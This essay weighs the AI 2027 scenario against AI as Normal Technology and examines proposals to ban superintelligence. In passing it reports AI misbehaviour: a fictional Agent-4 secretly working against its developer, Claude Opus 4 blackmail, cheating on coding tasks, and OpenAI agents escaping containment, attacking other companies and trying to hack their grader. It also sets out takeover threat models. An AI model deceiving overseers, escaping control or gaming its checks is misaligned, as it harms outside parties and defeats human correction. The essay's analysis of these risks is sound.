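
1. **Automated coding.** OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its models make its algorithms improve 50% faster. By March 2027 it has Agent-3, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. Its algorithms now improve four times as fast as they would without AI, and no faster than that, because coding is only one part of research.
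2. **Automated research.** OpenBrain trains its models in the skills they still lack, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Over the rest of 2027 they overtake people at these too.
3. **Loss of control.** OpenBrain's staff can neither set the models' goals directly nor check what they are. As training goes on they catch Agent-3 in fewer lies, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, its successor, Agent-4, works against the company while appearing to comply, and prepares to shape the next model.

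The story has one ending in which the race continues and another in which people slow it down. A reader can accept any step and doubt the next. AI might write all of a company's code but still choose experiments badly, or do all of the research but remain under control. The third step also depends on how OpenBrain's managers treat missing evidence. They cannot tell whether their safety training has worked, and they hold that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers".

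For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered the forecast much less reliable after 2026, when AI would be changing the pace of its own development, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. They offered to make bets and to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In a forum discussion of the forecast, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that this would not work with people who expect doom or utopia soon after. People who expect to die before they can spend the winnings have no reason to bet, so a useful bet must be about an earlier milestone, such as automated coding.

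### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that each stage has a speed limit. Developers improved self-driving cars by driving them, collecting data and driving them again, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

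Hospitals have similar reasons to be slow to adopt AI. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctors' diagnoses. Even where safety matters less, adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines.

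Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. Doubling the pace of research at Anthropic would therefore not refute it, but a rapid change in what hospitals, factories and offices produce would. More narrowly, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

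"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It favours putting most defences where an attack would take place. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and controls on dangerous materials hinder attackers whether or not they use a chatbot. The paper also calls for governments to fund research and collect information on how people use AI and how it fails.

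### The argument against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations as a basis for policy on catastrophic AI risks. An insurer has records of past car accidents and a poker player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or model for extinction by AI. Estimates of that risk are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, since a restriction might even increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

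Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to do so or not, and further measurements showed which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects decisions that nobody has made yet. They treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, like the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research might show whether it is.

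The comparison supports research, but astronomers had seven years and knew which measurements to make. Nobody knows which experiment would show that a future AI system can't deceive its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever reconcile the two worldviews.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing against any law whose justification depends on a single number, but their own advice also relies on judgements of likelihood. They present slow diffusion as the median outcome and cautiously recommend releasing models openly, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Open release is sensible only if such an AI is sufficiently unlikely. Without a number, readers can't tell how unlikely Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, or how unlikely it would have to be to justify open release.

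### The attack on the timeline model

A computer model supported the forecast that a superhuman coder might arrive in 2027. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. On this curve, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

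T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

The total can never exceed 10T. The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The curve takes about 37 months to rise from their starting point of 15 minutes to ten years of full-time work, the level Lifland required for a superhuman coder. Starting at 15 billionths of a second would add only eight months. The forecast arrival time therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on what AI can already do.

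titotal accepted that such a curve might serve as an approximation over a short period, but found the reasons for choosing it weak. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If anything, that would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The model also treated the 10% figure as certain, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

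The forecasters made several corrections. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and revised the model that same month. In July 2025, further changes moved the model's median date back by a year and a half. The team also replaced a graph that had shown the wrong curve. In December, the team's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* acknowledged a few mistakes but disputed most of the criticisms. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised the exchange as the way a model should improve, though he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

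Also in December, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, released the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The table shows how the team's forecasts changed afterwards. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything top human performers can, but faster and more cheaply.

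| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo) and 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
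| November 2026 | The same | All who wrote the update think it likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting automated coding from time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon, if any, would be long enough. The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their improved model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by that date at under 4%.

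The December 2025 correction had therefore moved the model away from what METR later reported. titotal was still right about the old model, because a badly supported forecast can turn out close to the truth. But a policymaker who dismissed rapid automation because its best-known model was flawed would have made a mistake, since the critique removed some of the support for an early date but gave no evidence for a late one.

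### Can anyone forecast the growth of knowledge?

A more radical objection is that nobody could repair such a model. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover. The physicist David Deutsch extends the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls forecasts that depend on knowledge not yet created "prophecy", and holds that people cannot even assign probabilities to such outcomes.

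*AI 2027* is vulnerable to this objection because its plot depends on discoveries. In March 2027, for example, OpenBrain finds a way for its models to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, which makes their reasoning hard for people to read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would be importantly different and more optimistic if developers never adopted this method and AI still reasoned in readable English when it automated research.

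Deutsch's objection also applies to *AI as Normal Technology*. Whether institutions take decades to absorb AI depends partly on what people discover about using it, and perhaps on what AI discovers, so his argument doesn't support the slower forecast.

Kokotajlo's record is some evidence against the strongest form of the argument. In a 2021 scenario, he predicted that models would reason step by step in text, that developers would give them more computing power to think with, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports. Deutsch could answer that the ideas already existed or that Kokotajlo was lucky, and one forecaster's successes can't rule out either. Overall progress may also be easier to forecast than particular discoveries, but trends can break. The faster pace METR measured in 2026 surprised forecasters who had studied the earlier trend closely.

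### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI resembles past technologies because its effects are gradual, and then that it is normal because it resembles them. Effects could be gradual at first and then accelerate. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes the related objection that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. If so, past technologies are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, but it doesn't follow that AI will spread faster than they did.

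The name "normal technology" can also mislead readers. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that it suggests smartphones and autocorrect, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mean changes as large as the Industrial Revolution. Almost any outcome could count as normal in that sense, so the testable part of their thesis is the speed of change.

A more serious difficulty is that some catastrophes could happen before AI is widely adopted. A terrorist needs access to only one capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences such as materials controls still work, and that defenders can use AI too. But the defenders are often hospitals, agencies and utilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly, and attackers are not slowed by procurement rules or safety boards. The evidence Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption is therefore also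 evidence that defences may lag behind attacks.

### A year of common ground

In July 2025, researchers from both sides attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen revised until they could all accept it.

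*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, reports that both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

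They also agreed that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. But they expected real-world bottlenecks to stop this from producing superintelligence.

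The agreement about timing lasted a year, until November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. The agreement was fragile from the start because Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was already 2030, just after the period it covered.

### The record by December 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They graded their own forecasts but published the individual results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best model scored 74.5% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

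Progress had fallen furthest behind AI 2027's forecast on the quantity that matters most to its argument, how much AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026, a post on the blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the forecasters' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount. By November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. This change depends on METR's central estimate of one company's total acceleration and its guess about how much of that acceleration AI had caused. METR would not have been surprised if the total were only 1.3-fold, and the lead would then shrink and might disappear.

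The scenario was also wrong about computing power, at least for Anthropic. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, less than a fortieth as many. If METR is right, Anthropic reached the predicted speed-up early, without the enormous training runs that produce it in the scenario.

The later steps of the *AI 2027* scenario remain untested. OpenAI's agents did escape containment in July 2026, but nobody has shown that they had a lasting goal of their own, as Agent-4 does in the scenario. The incident also fits poorly with the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's risks will come mainly from its deployment, because a model did damage while its developer was trying to contain it.

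The main prediction of AI as Normal Technology covers decades, so 20 months of evidence cannot confirm it. Its best figures came from a study of August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about a quarter more productive. At that rate, AI would have to assist 40% of working hours to raise output by 10%. These figures supported the slow view in 2024, but they don't measure adoption since then.

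More recent evidence, from revenue, favours faster adoption. Company figures collected by Lifland and Kokotajlo show revenue slightly ahead of even *AI 2027*'s forecast. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not how much more they produce with it. If METR is right, the clearest case of a large effect on output is AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles are weakest there, because developers can adopt their own models immediately and check much of the work by computer, so this case tells us little about AI's effect in hospitals.

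Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, are hard to refute as worded. They say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as badly calibrated probabilities or impatience. If AI beat expert forecasters because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could argue that this did not count. They also discount persuasion tests in which people gave up £20 to charity, since people often donate anyway. Neither prediction can be settled until they specify how far AI must outperform human forecasters, and how much it must persuade people to sacrifice, to prove them wrong.

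Another test was nearly specific. According to the discussion of *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Assistants of this kind went on sale in 2025 but, as *AI 2027* had predicted, few people used them. Having a date makes the test stronger, but people can still disagree about what counts as "fairly general" and how reliably an assistant has to work.

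### Why a vivid scenario is not evidence of its own likelihood

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations in 1983. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

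A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely.

It is equally wrong to dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. If there were twenty mutually exclusive ways to lose control of AI, each with a 1% chance, the total chance would be 20%. In AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027. If that month passes without a theft, the scenario as written will be false, but the chance of losing control of AI may hardly change.

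In Betz's terms, writing a scenario articulates a possibility but does not verify it. Two well-argued scenarios also don't cover every future, and Betz argues in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that people should plan for outcomes nobody has listed. For example, AI might transform research and warfare within a few years while most offices change slowly, which would fit neither forecast well.

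A scenario is still useful as a source of questions. *AI 2027* raises the questions of whether a developer would tell its government about a large speed-up in its internal AI research, and who could stop the work if safety tests were inconclusive. These questions are worth asking however likely the scenario is. Analysts who use robust decision making would look for weaknesses in a policy in much the same way.

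### Which policies depend on the forecast

The joint statement lists measures that both groups support, and their separate writings show where they part. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | If *AI 2027* is roughly right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosures, independent audits, whistleblower protection | Reveal a secret acceleration | Reveal how systems fail in use |
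| Technical expertise in government | Helps officials recognise the danger in time | Helps them regulate particular uses |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, for now | Denies power to a misaligned system | Prevents accidents |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads systems that nobody can control | Helps defenders and limits concentration of power |
| Licences that restrict who may build powerful AI | Keep the number of dangerous projects small | Concentrate power and create single points of failure |
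| A pause in frontier development | Gains time for safety research | Gives up benefits for little reason |

Both forecasts support the first three measures, for different reasons. The case for the last three depends on which forecast is closer to the truth. Lifland and colleagues now call for developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who expects AI to replace the best researchers in 2027 and thinks developers are not on course to control it has good reason to agree, but anyone who rejects either premise needs a different argument.

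Narayanan and Kapoor describe measures that help in any future as "no regret" policies. The label fits only in the sense that these policies should do little harm. Relying on them alone could still lead to very large regret as decision theorists measure it, which is the gap between the outcome of a choice and the outcome of the best alternative. If *AI 2027* is right, a government that passed only a disclosure law would still lose control of AI, even though both camps supported the law. Agreement between the two camps is a good reason to start with the shared measures, but it does not show that they are enough.

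Compromise on the other measures is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting access to AI might contain a superintelligence but would make society more vulnerable if AI is a normal technology, while open release does the reverse. A government can't combine the two and expect half the protection of each, because anyone can use a model once its weights are public. But it can delay open release, which is harder to undo than restriction. This favours caution about releasing the most capable models, though not weaker ones that other developers have already matched.

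In November 2025, both groups said they were working together on measurements that would show early which future is approaching. But they look for evidence in different places. Faster progress inside AI companies would support Kokotajlo's side, slow change in ordinary workplaces would support Narayanan and Kapoor's, and both could happen at once. To decide between the policies, a government would also need to know whether a model can do catastrophic damage before most of the economy has adopted it, which neither a time horizon nor an adoption survey measures.

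## The proposal to prohibit superintelligence

Some people who expect AI to surpass human abilities want governments to prohibit such AI before anyone builds it. They cannot point to an earlier disaster of the same kind, and the disaster itself might be the first direct evidence that they were right. A prohibition would also require giving up far more than disclosure rules or tests before release would.

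### The Statement and the draft agreement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed. The first signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

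In an FLI poll of Americans, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing superintelligence.

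The Statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty that specifies both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each of which could veto decisions. The table shows the main limits.

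| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using techniques from an approved list |
| Training a new model with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

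The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a secret training run of 10^24 operations would take them two years. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three more years of such improvement, the same chips could reach the same capability in 27 days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence.

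Governments would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Officials would check on research by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. The coalition could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, act to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They concede that no government is ready to agree to it, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

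### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). Much of the book consists of parables, but the argument has roughly five premises. Yudkowsky and Soares defend most of them more directly in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay they wrote with others at MIRI.

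1. AI can become far more capable than any person. Observation of narrower systems supports this. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A long stall near human level in many fields, despite more computing power and better methods, would count against it.
2. An AI that capable will pursue goals. The support is partly theory and partly the behaviour of present models, which complete ever longer tasks. Systems that could manage a year-long project but never tried to get round an obstacle or an order to stop would count against it.
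3. Present training methods will give it goals that its developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and on cases of misbehaviour. A reliable way to read a model's goals, which found the intended ones and correctly predicted how the model would act in unfamiliar situations, would count heavily against this.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect, and nobody could stop it. This is almost entirely theory. It would lose some support if people with weaker AI could reliably contain stronger AI, though they could only try this with systems well short of superintelligence.
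5. Developers get one try. They can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. This is also theory. Safety methods that kept working unchanged through several large jumps in capability would count against it.

The third premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. Nobody could have predicted from the pressures of natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a model. They think training is more like upbringing, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

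This considerably weakens the analogy with evolution. But a developer who can change every parameter still judges the results by the model's behavior, not its goals. Upbringing also works on children who already have human instincts, and even then some children learn to profess values they don't hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat cases of AI misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues also dispute this interpretation, answering that people do all these things and that the incidents are rare. This is a better objection to the word "alien" than to the danger, since a superintelligence that blackmailed people would be dangerous even if it had learned to do so from human examples.

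### Could anything refute it in advance?

Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, and complain that the current theory only explains events after they happen. They do not expect to be shown a murderous superintelligence as evidence. A forum post, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, also argues that such predictions are needed. It still takes the risk seriously, but distrusts high probabilities of doom because people who expect doom give such different reasons.

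Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because we know a great deal about what coworkers want, mostly from being human ourselves, and much less about what goes on inside a model.

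If misbehaviour supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, an absence of misbehaviour has to count against it. Suppose someone thinks an AI's goals are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Suppose also that serious misbehaviour has a 90% chance of turning up in a given year if they are hard to control and a 60% chance if they are easy. By Bayes' rule, a year with serious misbehaviour raises the probability that goals are hard to control from 50% to 60%, and a year without it lowers that probability from 50% to 20%. So evidence from weak systems can count against the third premise, provided that its supporters say beforehand what a year without serious misbehaviour would look like.

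Barnett and colleagues argue that developers will keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing faults and fixing them, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Those models were too weak to resist correction, so their record does not show that the method works on AI that could resist it. Barnett and colleagues also expect a long period of intermediate systems, which they compare to Microsoft because nobody can simply switch it off, but it can't take over the world.

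The summer of 2026 was a small test of this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents started to break loose in May and attacked other companies in July, and that the company disclosed it only at the end of July. People noticed the problem before it became catastrophic, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but they were slow, and the repair was incomplete. In September, another internal model exploited a network error to gain limited access to the internet, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026).

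The charge of unfalsifiability undermines the book's near-certainty, because the last two premises have hardly faced a test they could have failed, but it does not disprove the danger. Kraus (2025) fairly describes the questions as unsettled in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, because an unsettled question is a reason for concern but not for confidence in either answer.

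### What exactly would be illegal?

FLI's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The introduction to the Statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets the threshold at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system might meet the first definition years before the second, so two signatories could disagree about when a developer had broken the ban.

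Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, but under their draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore measure chips and operations instead of intelligence. This means vagueness is a good objection to the Statement's wording but not to every ban on superintelligence.

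The draft's precise limits would also prohibit harmless models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so both would have been illegal. Like any compute threshold, the limits would go out of date. The draft's section on research is less precise, because officials would have to decide which ideas "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

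Lorica makes the same objection to proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. Companies already use coding agents to improve their training software, and Lorica asks whether that would count as recursive self-improvement. Until advocates answer, a developer can't know what the rule forbids. The objection shows that the rule needs redrafting, but it doesn't show that the practice is safe.

### Power, secrecy and lost benefits

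Opponents fear that a ban would give governments too much power, because officials would track chips, inspect computing facilities and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. This could happen only if a superintelligence can be controlled, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for anything built with present methods. The prospect should still worry people who expect AI to be controllable and very powerful. It won't persuade people who expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, because they see no such danger to justify the inspections.

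A ban could also lead developers to continue in secret. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues name secret state projects as one of the main threats to their proposed agreement. They also find it hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Their main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Four countries outside it, one of which had withdrawn, still acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty can do a lot of good despite those four failures, but by MIRI's reasoning a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous can still object to a ban on these grounds.

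The lost benefits could be very large. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a ban answer that medicine needs specialised tools, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, not a general superintelligence. The draft lets people keep using existing models and building safe, specialised ones. How much of the benefit this would preserve depends on how much narrow tools can do, and a general model that could run a whole research programme might achieve things they can't. Even an enormous loss would have to be weighed against the risk of extinction, and it would not show that the risk is small.

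### When could the ban end?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. This differs from a ban only if the demand can be met. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many must agree. A group of dissenting scientists could therefore block a consensus indefinitely, or a government that wanted to proceed quickly could declare that one existed.

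Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers get only one try. If success with weaker AI is little evidence of success with superintelligence, a long record of such successes can't show that it is safe to proceed. People who fully accept the one-try claim would need a well-supported theory of how these systems form their goals before lifting the ban. Nobody knows whether or when there will be one, so they should say that their ban might be permanent in practice.

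Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because learning about alignment from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would learn much more during a halt now than they would have in 2023, though the models left in use would also be more dangerous.

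### Neither unrefuted nor unproved is enough

Withstanding criticism strongly supports a claim only if the critics had a real chance of refuting it. The case for a ban has withstood hostile criticism, but while critics can test whether AI keeps improving, whether it pursues goals and whether training produces the intended goals, they can hardly test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. The fact that nobody has refuted that last claim is therefore poor support for a worldwide halt lasting decades, especially if more burdensome measures need stronger support. The same reasoning would also justify building superintelligence, because nobody has refuted the claim that developers will keep it under control.

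Developers rely on unproved claims, such as that they will recognise a dangerous model in time and be able to correct it. They therefore can't justify continuing development on the grounds that nobody has proved the danger.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a strong argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that a ban is the right thing to do. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without a ban, r the share of that risk which the ban would remove, and a the chance that the ban itself would cause a comparable catastrophe, for instance through a war over enforcement. The ban makes a catastrophe less likely only if

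p × r > a.

If r is 30%, a has to be below 3% when p is 10%, and below 0.3% when p is 1%. Most of the public argument is about p, but r and a are just as uncertain and much less studied. Maximin does not settle whether to prohibit superintelligence, since a ban could fail in secret.

Present evidence supports the first stages of the MIRI plan much more strongly than the full treaty. Locating chips and developing ways to verify an agreement would raise r without committing anyone to a halt. People with other aims recommend similar work. For example, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy for securing American advantage that includes technology to verify possible agreements.

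These preparations don't answer the argument for stopping soon. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, that chips are spreading, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Many people who build AI moved closer to supporting a ban during 2026, though few endorsed one. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and suggested that companies may have to slow down (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*). In July, a meeting of Nobel laureates issued the Rome Declaration, which the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes as a call to slow AI.

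Later that month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for brakes in case the world needs them, and adds that the signatories disagree with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the cause was once supported mainly by academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres.

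In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei fears that a similar group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast that goes beyond what the incident showed. But the incident did strengthen the second and third premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

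Some campaigners called for stronger measures. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning it.

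China's reaction matters most for any treaty, and the signs were mixed. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", but the White House took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

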